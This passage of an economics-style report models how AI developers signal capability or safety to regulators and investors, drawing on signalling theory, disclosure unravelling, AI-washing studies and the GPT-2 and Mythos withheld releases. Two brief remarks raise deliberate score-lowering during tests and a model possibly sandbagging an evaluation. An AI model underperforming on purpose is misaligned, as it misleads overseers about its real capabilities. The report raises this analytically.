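*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from strict rules, which this report has so far treated as a burden. A mandatory product standard may shut out a dominant firm's small competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The dominant firm also gains immediately, whereas a firm that drives out rivals by cutting prices must first lose money.

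In their model, the strategy pays if the standard raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's own average cost. Suppose the standard adds ΔC to the small firms' marginal cost and leaves consumers' demand for the product unchanged. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by

Δp = ΔC / (1 + ε/(η(1 − σ))),

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers respond to the price, and η how strongly the small firms' supply does. With σ = 0.6, ε = 1 and η = 2, the price rises by four ninths of ΔC. A standard that costs the small firms $9 a unit then benefits the dominant firm as long as its own average cost rises by less than $4.

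For an AI developer, this corresponds to a negative R. If R = −1, the high reputation is worth 6 + 1 = 7, and the developer wants both investors and the regulator to believe the claim. This removes the conflict between the two audiences that made public talk partly informative in the previous section, so both types say the same thing and the regulator learns nothing. If the regulator believed every claim, it would always be strict, and its expected loss would be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 instead of 2.0. Any positive share of credulous investors makes exaggeration strictly dominant, under the same proviso as before.

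Whether R is negative for leading developers depends on how the rules are written. Fixed costs, such as a testing department or a reporting system, take up a smaller share of a large company's budget, and a developer that has already built the required safeguards may pay very little to comply. But rules that apply only above a capability threshold affect the leaders first. Rules also can't raise the costs of rivals they don't cover, such as foreign developers or people who run models they have already downloaded. In such cases, Salop and Scheffman's mechanism would work in reverse, and the rules would raise the leaders' costs relative to their rivals'.

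### The charge that developers profit from alarm

In October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump adviser who later attributed the restrictions on Mythos to Amodei's warning, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that favoured it. Another version of the charge is that developers spread fear for publicity, as when a critic used the phrase "fear-based marketing" about Claude Mythos Preview. The regulatory version makes sense only if R is negative, while the publicity version requires only that B be larger than R, because a system dangerous enough to frighten officials must also be powerful.

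In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that words such as "reasoning", "hallucination" and "alignment" have a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. Companies and researchers benefit when investors and policymakers hear the everyday meaning, and can retreat to the technical one when challenged. In their account, this needn't be intentional, because institutions reward such language whether or not its users are sincere. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how much money or influence the vocabulary brings. Most of their examples also make systems seem more human, which isn't the same as more dangerous.

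The usual reply is that a sincere developer would say the same words. A company that has found its system to be hazardous, and cares about the consequences, will warn officials and ask for rules. The fact that it may also profit doesn't make the warning false. A critic who infers bad faith from the warning alone therefore makes the same mistake as an official who infers danger from it, since both treat as evidence something that they would have heard either way. Sincere and opportunistic developers should differ in other respects:

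| What to observe | If the developer profits from alarm | If the developer is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Reports after an ordinary test result | Alarm again, or no report | Reassurance |
| The rules it asks for | Duties that it already meets and rivals don't | Duties that would also delay its own products |
| When it issues warnings | Around share offerings and launches | After worrying results |
| Private messages between staff | Doubts about the public warnings | The same worries |

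Outsiders can most easily follow the reports that come after ordinary results. Suppose a sincere developer gets worrying results for one system in five, as in the running example, and reassures the public about the other four, while an opportunistic developer offers reassurance only one time in ten. Each reassuring report is then eight times as likely to come from the sincere developer, and each warning is 4.5 times as likely to come from the opportunistic one. A long record of nothing but warnings should therefore count against a company, unless outsiders have other evidence that its systems have become hazardous. As systems improve, a sincere developer will have more to warn about, so such a record will become weaker evidence of opportunism.

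The other observations are harder to use. A sincere company may recommend the safeguards it already has because it thinks they work. Worrying results tend to coincide with product launches because companies test models before releasing them. Private messages would be the best evidence, but they normally become public only in court or through former staff.

Two facts from the first section count against the regulatory version of the charge in Anthropic's case. Its report on Claude Opus 5's skill at influence campaigns was reassuring, and the restrictions after Amodei's warning about Mythos hit Anthropic's own products, so R was positive at that point. Neither fact settles the matter, because a company can reassure selectively, and it can ask for helpful rules and get harmful ones. They are even weaker evidence against the publicity version, in which a developer accepts some burden for a larger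 market gain.

### Evidence of inflated claims

"AI washing" is the usual name for corporate claims about AI that go beyond what a company does. Li's study covers 721 American companies from 2016 to mid-2024. Li measured "talk" from managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls, using a language model to keep only statements about current AI development inside the company. Li measured "walk" from the share of job descriptions in employees' online résumés that mentioned AI. Companies that talked more about AI than others also employed more AI staff. But when a company talked about AI more than it usually did, its AI staff didn't grow faster over the next two years, although such talk did predict hiring before 2019.

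Li also found that incentives mattered as the B − R rule predicts. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, companies whose chief executives had the most wealth tied to the share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives had the least. Their AI hiring rose little, if at all, by comparison.

These results don't show that any particular statement was false. Staffing changes slowly, and stable differences between companies explain most of its variation, so there is little left for talk to predict. Résumés also don't capture AI services that a company buys. On the later poster, Li counts 246 cases up to mid-2022 in which a company talked about AI and then hired no AI staff for two years, but this count covers talk about future plans, while the earlier paper covers talk about current work.

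Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined 33,064 filings by S&P 500 companies. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent, but those describing AI in actual use became only 3.3 times as frequent, so their share fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Karasan sorted the passages with a small language model and corrected its errors using 1,000 passages that a person had checked. The decline remains when Karasan compares companies in the same industry or looks only at annual reports. The study shows that companies' talk about AI has become vaguer, but it can't show that it has become less true, because a passage that doesn't describe actual use may be an honest account of a risk or an investment.

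Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, compared Chinese companies' AI vocabulary and presentation slides with their patents, software assets and pay for technical staff. Like Li, they found that a company's talk didn't predict its later investment. Estimates of how common AI washing is are less reliable, because they depend on the thresholds researchers choose. In a companion paper on 4,892 Chinese companies, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), they report initially flagging 21,847 of 88,412 cases as in the top quarter of their industry for talk and the bottom quarter for investment. That would mean about 99% of the heaviest talkers were also among the lowest investors, which is hard to believe. China's securities regulator had confirmed violations in 1,247 cases, or 1.4%. The companion paper also credits Li with a rate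 of 10.8% for American companies, but that figure isn't in Li's 2025 paper.

Some companies that talk a lot about AI are also spending heavily on it. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), all the recent growth in listed companies' capital and research spending came from the largest firms that speak positively about AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* concludes that at least some firms are making the investments their talk implies. Li's sample leaves out technology companies, which may explain much of the difference. This omission also limits what the study can show about AI developers, whose investment is rarely in doubt. Outsiders want to know how capable developers' systems are, and counts of staff or patents don't measure that.

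Securities regulators have pursued cruder claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000. According to the trade publication PLANADVISER, Delphia had said for four years that machine learning informed its investment recommendations, but the SEC found that it lacked the technology to do this. Delphia and another adviser, Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in 2024. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Kubient told investors in its share offering that its AI tool prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, although it had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought parallel cases against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping start-up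 Nate, over allegedly false statements (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025).

In the Delphia and Kubient cases the technology was missing or untested, which an investigator can establish from company records. It would be much harder to prove that a working model was somewhat less capable than its developer claimed. The SEC may soon face that problem. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in an October 2026 interview that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures to investors, though he named no companies (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026).

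### Why understatement leaves fewer traces

None of these cases involves a developer that told officials its system was weaker than it was. The B − R rule predicts such understatement wherever strict rules cost more than a powerful reputation brings in, but it may be missing from the record because it is harder to detect than exaggeration. Investors who lose money on an exaggerated claim have a reason to sue and can point to a loss. When a developer understates a hazard, nobody may find out unless the hazard causes harm. Statements to officials are often confidential, and officials generally ask for them because they can't check the facts themselves.

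A developer can also keep officials uninformed without lying to them, by not running a test whose result might trigger a rule or by describing a worrying result as uncertain. Deliberately lowering a model's scores during a test is more active, but the result may also look honest. Exaggeration is much easier to detect, so the record of AI washing is weak evidence of which kind of lie is more common.

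Customers may punish understatement if they discover it. In an experiment with 401 participants, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, in *AI-washing*, found that people were less willing to buy from a company that had falsely denied using AI. But denying that a product uses AI differs from playing down what a model can do, and a regulator can't rely on customers to discover a hazard that the developer hasn't disclosed.

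## Costly signals: withheld releases, opened models and binding promises

In the running example, passing for the high type is worth 3 to a low-type developer, so it will make any claim a high type makes. But it won't copy an action that costs it more than 3. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used the example of education to work out when such an action reveals the truth.

### Spence's condition

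In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart when hiring. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a level y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get that much education if y* is at least 1, because the extra pay wouldn't exceed their cost. The more productive ones will if y* is at most 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, employers can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education, even if education doesn't make workers more productive.

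More generally, let G be what a sender gains if observers take it for the better type, and s the size of the signal. Each unit costs the genuine type c_g and an imitator c_m. The genuine type is willing to pay if c_g·s ≤ G, and the imitator gives up if c_m·s ≥ G, so the signal separates them when

G/c_m ≤ s ≤ G/c_g.

A range of such signals exists only if c_g is smaller than c_m. Economists call this condition *single crossing* because the two types' indifference curves cross just once.

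In the running example, G = B − R = 3. With c_g = 1 and c_m = 2, any signal from 1.5 to 3 separates the types. At the smallest, 1.5, a high type earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, slightly more than the 1.2 it gets when observers learn nothing. A low type's payoff drops from 1.2 to 0, and the regulator's expected loss falls from 2.0 to 0. At s = 2.5, however, the high type would earn only 0.5, less than it would get if nobody could signal. Spence found that job-market signalling likewise leaves less productive workers worse off and may harm more productive ones too.

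Spence points out that a worker who gets a degree need not be trying to signal anything. Likewise, an AI company that delays a launch to finish its tests sends a signal whether it means to or not. Spence also notes that a characteristic can be informative for one kind of job and useless for another. In the same way, an action that separates capable developers from weak ones may not show which ones are careful.

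### Which signal observers should expect

Every signal level from 1.5 to 3 can be an equilibrium, and so can silence, provided observers would attribute any unexpected signal to a low type. The intuitive criterion, which had no force in the first section because messages were free, here eliminates all but the separating equilibrium with the lowest signal. Suppose observers expect a signal of 2.5 and a developer sends 1.6. A low type would lose by this even if everyone took it for a high type, since 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, so observers should conclude that the developer is a high type. High types can therefore lower their signal to just above 1.5. Silence fails for a similar reason. A signal of 1 would leave a low type with at most 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 1.2 it earns from silence, while a high type could earn 2.

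*Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) introduced divine equilibrium, which further restricts what observers may believe after an unexpected signal. Under criterion D1, a stricter version from Cho and Kreps, observers attribute the signal to the type that would gain from sending it under the wider range of reactions. If all developers are expected to stay silent and one sends a signal of 0.5, a low type gains only if the observers' reaction is worth more than 2.2 to it, while a high type gains if the reaction is worth more than 1.7. The high type therefore gains in every case where the low type does, and also when the reaction is worth between 1.7 and 2.2, so D1 attributes the signal entirely to the high type. The intuitive criterion can't settle this case, because both types would gain from the best possible reaction.

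*Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* (Eső and Schummer, 2009) gives a rationale for the outcome that the D1 criterion selects in a broad class of signalling games. This least-cost separating outcome is the only one from which no group of types can deviate in a way that observers could interpret unambiguously.

The selected outcome can still be absurd. If 95% of developers were high types, all developers could stay silent, accept strict rules and earn an average of 6 × 0.95 − 3 = 2.7. Both criteria rule this out and select the separating equilibrium, in which high types earn 1.5 and low types nothing. Developers would spend an average of over $140 million each to save the regulator $20 million. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) proposed a different test, partly to avoid selecting separating equilibria that make no sense. The criteria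 are better as a guide to what a sceptical observer could reasonably infer than as a forecast of what companies will do.

### Opening a model and withholding one

Opening a model to outside users hurts a weak developer more than a strong one in one respect, because it exposes the model's failures. Customers who expected a breakthrough stop paying, and researchers publish the mistakes. If a weak developer loses 2 in this way from each month of open access and a strong one loses 1, the numbers match those above, and one and a half months of access is enough.

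Opening a model also has a cost that falls mainly on strong developers. Their systems are hazardous, so outsiders may use them to do damage, and the developer may be held responsible. If misuse adds 1.5 to the strong developer's monthly cost, then c_g = 2.5 and c_m = 2, and no period of access separates the types. The problem is worse when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter it, because the developer can't take them back. Giving access only to a limited group of expert users keeps most of the exposure and removes much of the misuse.

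Withholding a model "because it is dangerous" has the opposite cost structure. A developer with a powerful model gives up large sales by holding it back, and one with an ordinary model gives up little. Suppose each quarter of delay costs the first developer 2 and the second 1. Only a delay of at least 3 quarters deters the second from imitating the first, but the first is willing to delay for at most 1.5 quarters, so no length of delay can separate them. The inference under criterion D1 also reverses. If all developers normally release their models and one unexpectedly holds back, any reaction that would make this worthwhile for a developer with a powerful model would also make it worthwhile for one with an ordinary model, so observers should suspect that the model is ordinary.

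Later sales can make a delay informative again. Suppose customers wait for the powerful model and its developer eventually recovers 75% of the delayed sales, while rivals overtake the ordinary model in the meantime. Then c_g falls to 0.5, c_m stays at 1, and a delay of three to six quarters separates the types.

Evidence can also repair it by raising the cost of a false claim. If exposure by outside testers would cost a weak developer 2, its total cost of imitation is s + 2, and a delay of 1 to 1.5 quarters is enough. If exposure would cost it 3, the strong developer wouldn't need to withhold anything.

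| Signal (G = 3) | Cost per unit, strong developer | Cost per unit, weak developer | Levels that separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a model, little misuse | 1 | 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Opening a model, costly misuse | 2.5 | 2 | None |
| Withholding a model | 2 | 1 | None |
| Withholding, most sales recovered later | 0.5 | 1 | 3 to 6 |
| Withholding, with a loss of 2 if exposed | 2 | 1, plus 2 | 1 to 1.5 |

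Both fixes depend on timing. If a developer with a weak model raises money while withholding the model, it will already have the market gain by the time customers discover the weakness, unless investors can claim that gain back.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fluent prose. It published benchmark results, sample passages and a version about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the full model, saying people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

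OpenAI had no product to sell, so it lost almost no revenue by withholding GPT-2, and a laboratory with a worse model would have lost just as little. The delay was therefore very weak evidence of the model's power. The samples were better evidence, although OpenAI had chosen them and disclosed that the best known, a news story about unicorns, took ten tries. The smaller versions were better still, since anybody could run them and see how quality improved with size.

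Once the full model was public, outsiders could confirm that it wrote better than its predecessors. The predicted wave of abuse had not appeared. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already trained their own version in August with about $50,000 of cloud computing, so by then the delay gave little protection.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, much more money was at stake. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received access so that they could secure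 their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing". He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a reason to belittle the model, but others raised a similar complaint. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves and that the human role in finding the flaws was unclear.

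The announcement cost Anthropic sales, but a weaker developer would have lost less. The losses were also short-lived, because participants were to pay for the model once the free usage ran out, and on June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic described Fable 5's capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Ordinary customers could then judge Anthropic's general claims, but Fable 5's safeguards blocked much of the cybersecurity work that had caused the alarm.

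The free usage was a poor signal too, because it would cost a developer less if the model was bad and partners ignored it. The $4 million donation would cost any developer the same, however good its model was. Project Glasswing was informative mainly because Anthropic gave the model to some of the world's best-equipped security teams, several of them at competing companies, and a weak model would have embarrassed it within weeks. Withholding the model from others was much less informative. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of flaws that were still unpatched. A hash is a short code computed from a document that lets anyone check later that the document existed and hasn't changed.

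### What outside checks found

The most detailed review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equally good relied partly on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and on benchmarks that both models had nearly maxed out.

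Much of the jump came from four benchmarks. One is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic supported the development of two others, so the review is less independent than it looks. The fourth came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which simulates attacks on whole networks. In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed a simulation that no other model had completed. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the Institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

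The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search for them also rose sharply, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI scanners. Of the five problems Mythos Preview then flagged in curl, one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

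Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 22, 2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In open-source software, where outsiders can follow the work, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. For flaws of all severities, the company's public dashboard showed 1,596 reported and 97 fixed (Openwall, 2026).

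Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: maintainers were still within the usual 90-day window, some had made fixes without announcing them, and many were overwhelmed. The first reason has weakened with time. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings across 113 software projects. It also found more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's figure, by then 91.4%, for the share of findings that were real.

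Neither count measures the model's skill well. The number of fixes depends on how much time volunteers have, and a duplicate is often a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Withdrawn findings are more damaging, but they would need to be sorted by why they were withdrawn. The checks support Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws but only partly settle its claim about finding them. Altman's phrase may still describe Anthropic's motive.

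Restricted releases have since become more common. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A TIME article found that other leading companies were also restricting their most capable models, according to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026). If every high type and a tenth of low types restrict their models, a restriction raises observers' belief that a developer is a high type from 0.2 to 0.71. If half of low types do so, the belief rises only to 0.33.

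### Sunk costs and tied hands

The developer loses something by sending any of the signals described so far, whether or not its claim is true. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes such *sunk costs* from *tied hands*, where the sender loses something only if it fails to do what it said. For example, a government sinks costs when it mobilises troops, while a leader ties their hands by making a public threat if backing down would lose them support.

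In the running example, suppose a developer signs contracts that make it forfeit 3 if its system turns out to be ordinary. A low type then gains nothing by claiming to be high. A high type never has to forfeit anything, so it keeps the whole 3, compared with 1.5 after the smallest sunk cost that would deter a low type. Fearon likewise finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. But somebody must establish that the developer's system is ordinary and then collect the forfeit, and companies don't always keep promises that nobody enforces.

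Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's distinction combines when the signaller bears the cost with whether that cost depends on later conduct. Separating these two questions gives four kinds of signal.

| | Cost falls whatever the developer does later | Cost depends on what the developer does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | Sunk cost: a donation to security groups | Reducible cost: a deposit that the developer gets back if it keeps its word |
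| **Later** | Instalment cost: years of funding for a testing programme | Tied hands: a forfeit for breaking a public promise |

In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands made a sender more credible only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments tested how people perceive signals between states, so investors or regulators may react differently.

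Real actions often mix the categories. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that mobilising troops sinks costs and also improves the chance of winning a war. This makes bluffing possible, whereas nobody bluffs in Fearon's model. Similarly, offering free use of an AI model costs the developer money now but may win paying customers later.

### Signalling good intentions

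A regulator also wants to know whether a developer will behave responsibly. Rosenstock uses the term *beneficence signaling* for all the ways developers can show that their technology and working methods benefit society, from lists of ethical principles to independent audits. A statement of principles signals ethical intent only if companies that make such statements reliably behave better than those that don't. Rosenstock also sees a dilemma: a company can send a cheap signal without changing its behaviour, but an expensive one may leave it unable to compete.

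CSET's study *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied the four kinds of signal to AI. CSET counts public commitments to test models as tied hands, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treats this delay as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but its earlier release of ChatGPT had set off such a rush and overshadowed the signal. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

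The Claude delay has the same weakness as every withheld release. A company whose model wasn't ready would also have waited, and would have lost less by waiting, so the delay shows restraint only to those who already know that the model was good enough to sell. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies and governments may judge the costs of a signal differently. An official may see a sacrifice in what the company considers an ordinary product decision, or overlook one that the company considers large.

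Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, formally model the problem as a game between two states. State A is about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI and may be restrained or aggressive. State B can't tell which, and can start a war to stop A. Suppose war would lower each side's payoff by 2, and using the advantage against B would be worth 4 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one.

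Sunk costs can't separate the two types in this model, because an aggressive state would match any cost that a restrained state would accept to prove itself. The restrained state would accept a cost of up to 2 to avoid the war, while the aggressive state would accept up to 6 because it avoids the same war and also gets to use its advantage.

With tied hands, by contrast, both types of A promise not to use their advantage and keep that promise if breaking it would forfeit at least 4. B still can't tell which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because neither will use the advantage. The types separate completely only if the forfeit is at least 6 and an aggressive state prefers war to leaving its advantage unused.

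Patell and Guest also drop the assumption that a state's type stays fixed. Leaders and their aims change, so a restrained A may turn aggressive once it has the power. If B would lose 10 if A used its advantage, B should hold off only if it puts the chance of A turning aggressive at no more than 2/10.

A developer that promises its regulator to hold back a dangerous system is in a comparable position, except that it wants to avoid strict rules rather than war. A company that intends to cut corners gains more from avoiding those rules than a careful one does, so money spent on visible good works shouldn't reassure the regulator much. A large enough forfeit for breaking the promise could, and it is easier to impose on a company than on a dominant state because courts still have power over the company. But chief executives and boards change too, and a forfeit that looks ruinous today may look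 small beside the profits from a later system. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow, to be lost if it breaks its promise, and add to the escrow as its economy grows.

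## Verifiable evidence and the meaning of silence

In the running example, a high-type developer had to spend at least 1.5 on a costly signal to prove its type. If it has test results that outsiders can check, it can publish those instead, and a low type has no such results to publish. The high type then keeps the full 3. The low type gets 0 even if it stays silent, because observers know that a high type would have published its results. The regulator's expected loss falls to zero.

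### Why silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the logic with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie, but may say as little as it likes. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

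The same reasoning applies to a developer and its regulator. Suppose capability has five levels, numbered 1 to 5 and all equally likely, and the developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible. It can publish proof of its level or publish nothing. If every developer stays silent, the regulator's estimate is the average, 3. A level-1 developer would rather prove its level, and once the regulator expects this, its estimate for a silent developer rises to 3.5, the average of the remaining levels.

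| Levels that publish | Regulator's estimate after silence | Who gains by publishing next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Level 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | Level 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | Level 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 4.5 | Level 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 5 | Nobody: level 5 is known either way |

Economists call this *unravelling*. A developer and a regulator who both understand the argument will go straight to the outcome in the last row without playing out the earlier steps.

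Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a seller with any number of facts to show or hide, and mentions a regulated firm addressing its regulator as another application. In equilibrium, the buyer shows "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the seller withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom rules out a babbling equilibrium here, because a regulator that ignored a precise, checked result would act against its own interests.

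Grossman shows that even a seller with no rivals ends up disclosing everything, so unravelling could also work on a developer whose system has no equal. But the argument requires that statements be true and can be checked without effort or expense, that the regulator know the developer has the evidence, and that it notice when something is missing.

### One silence, two audiences

If investors are the only audience, the order reverses. Developers at level 5 publish first, then those at level 4, and so on, until investors treat silence as proof of level 1.

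A public report reaches both audiences, so the meaning of a gap depends on which audience matters more to the developer. In the running example, with B = 6 and R = 3, a reputation for having a powerful system helps the developer more than strict rules hurt it. High types therefore publish, and silence indicates a weak system. A regulator that treated every gap as a hidden hazard would put strict rules on the wrong developers.

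With B = 2, silence is ambiguous. A high type wants to hide, since it would earn −1 if observers were certain of its type. A low type could prove its type by publishing, but it would then earn 0, less than the 0.4 it earns when nobody publishes and investors still give it some chance of being a high type. If both types stay silent, neither gains by publishing, and the regulator's expected loss remains 2.0. Unravelling is also an equilibrium. If the regulator and investors treat silence as proof of a high type, a low type earns −1 by staying silent, so it publishes. Both types prefer the silent equilibrium.

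A regulator should therefore interpret missing results differently depending on the field. Because skill in cybersecurity sells and skill at designing pathogens doesn't, a developer that omits a cybersecurity result may well be hiding a disappointing score, while a missing biology result is more worrying.

The two audiences also need different kinds of proof. To impress investors, a developer must show that its system has at least a certain level of capability, which it can do with a demonstration, such as having the system break into a well-defended test network. To reassure a regulator, it must show that the system has at most a certain level of capability. Failing a test doesn't establish that, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have been sandbagging. Reassuring results are therefore only partly verifiable, whoever designed the test, and unravelling should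 work less well on a developer that wants to look harmless than on one that wants to look powerful.

Grossman argues that sellers can use a warranty to signal qualities that are too costly to verify. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can tell when it breaks down. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers conclude that the seller is hiding something. A developer that can't prove its system harmless could agree to pay for specified kinds of damage, much like the forfeits in the previous section. A regulator could learn little from such an offer about the largest harms, which could cost more than the company owns.

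### When publishing has a cost

Preparing evidence takes staff time, and publishing it may help rivals or attackers. Suppose that this costs the developer 1.2, measured in the same units as the regulator's estimate. Levels 1 and 2 then publish and levels 3 to 5 stay silent, so the regulator's estimate after silence is the average of 3, 4 and 5, which is 4. Each level compares its own number plus 1.2 with 4:

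| Level | Developer's loss if it publishes | Developer's loss if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4 | Publish |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4 | Publish |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4 | Stay silent |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4 | Stay silent |
| 5 | 6.2 | 4 | Stay silent |

No developer gains by switching, whatever its system's level, so this is an equilibrium. The regulator now learns the exact level of the two least capable systems but can't tell the middling ones from the most hazardous, which is the distinction it most needs to make.

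There is a second equilibrium at the same cost. If the regulator expects only developers at levels 4 and 5 to stay silent, its estimate after silence is 4.5. A developer at level 3 then prefers to publish, with a loss of 4.2, while one at level 4 stays silent because publishing would mean a loss of 5.2. A regulator that announces a harsher interpretation of silence may therefore get more disclosure, and that interpretation will be correct.

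How much the regulator learns depends on the size of the cost. Below 0.5, developers at levels 1 to 4 all publish and silence identifies level 5, so the regulator still learns everything. Above 2.5, no developer publishes. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, the standard one in accounting research, has a similar pattern, in which managers release news above a threshold and withhold the rest. Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure* that the threshold rises with the cost of disclosure. It falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. By that logic, more accurate capability tests should make developers more willing to publish the results.

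Outsiders seldom know what disclosure would cost a particular company. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this by giving each firm a random disclosure cost that only the firm observes. In the model, firms disclose more when costs and other obstacles are lower and when the firm's value is more uncertain. Contrary to a common belief, a positive cost need not lead any firm to hide bad news. If disastrous values are common enough, observers interpret silence so unfavourably that even firms with poor results pay to disclose.

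Their model also explains why companies sometimes publish unfavourable results. If the cost of publishing is fixed and known to everybody, firms release only news that is good enough to justify it. If the cost varies, a firm with bad news may still publish when its cost is low. In the earnings forecasts that Bertomeu and colleagues analyse, managers reported many negative surprises, which the older models would rule out. A worrying test result in a developer's report is therefore weak evidence that the developer would publish every worrying result, since the cost of publishing that one may simply have been low.

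When there are several equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the one in which observers interpret silence most favourably, since managers could propose that interpretation and observers would have no reason to reject it. In the five-level example, this means observers estimate a silent developer's level at 4 rather than 4.5. Developers at levels 3 to 5 are better off as a result, and those at levels 1 and 2 do equally well either way. However, a regulator would prefer the other equilibrium, and unlike a crowd of investors, it can commit in advance to how it will interpret silence.

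For AI, publishing evidence of a capability probably does more harm the more dangerous the capability is. A detailed account of a successful attack is more useful to criminals than one of a failed attack. When Anthropic and OpenAI declined to publish how their models had found weaknesses in encryption, outsiders could infer very little from the missing details, because a responsible company would have withheld them too. This reason does not justify withholding an overall score.

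### When there may be nothing to publish

A developer that publishes nothing may have run no test. Ronald Dye introduced this possibility in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a paper on why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the firm's earnings. If outsiders can't confirm that a manager knows nothing, a manager with bad news can pretend to be ignorant. Bertomeu and colleagues treat this as a special case of random disclosure costs, in which the cost is either zero or infinite.

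Suppose one developer in five has no results, whatever its level, and the others can publish theirs for free. Levels 1 to 3 publish if they can. Levels 4 and 5 hide among the developers that have nothing to show. Silence then comes from three sources: untested systems, which average 3 and make up 0.2 of all cases, and tested systems at levels 4 and 5, which make up 0.16 each. The regulator's estimate is

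(0.2 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.16 × 5) / 0.52 ≈ 3.92.

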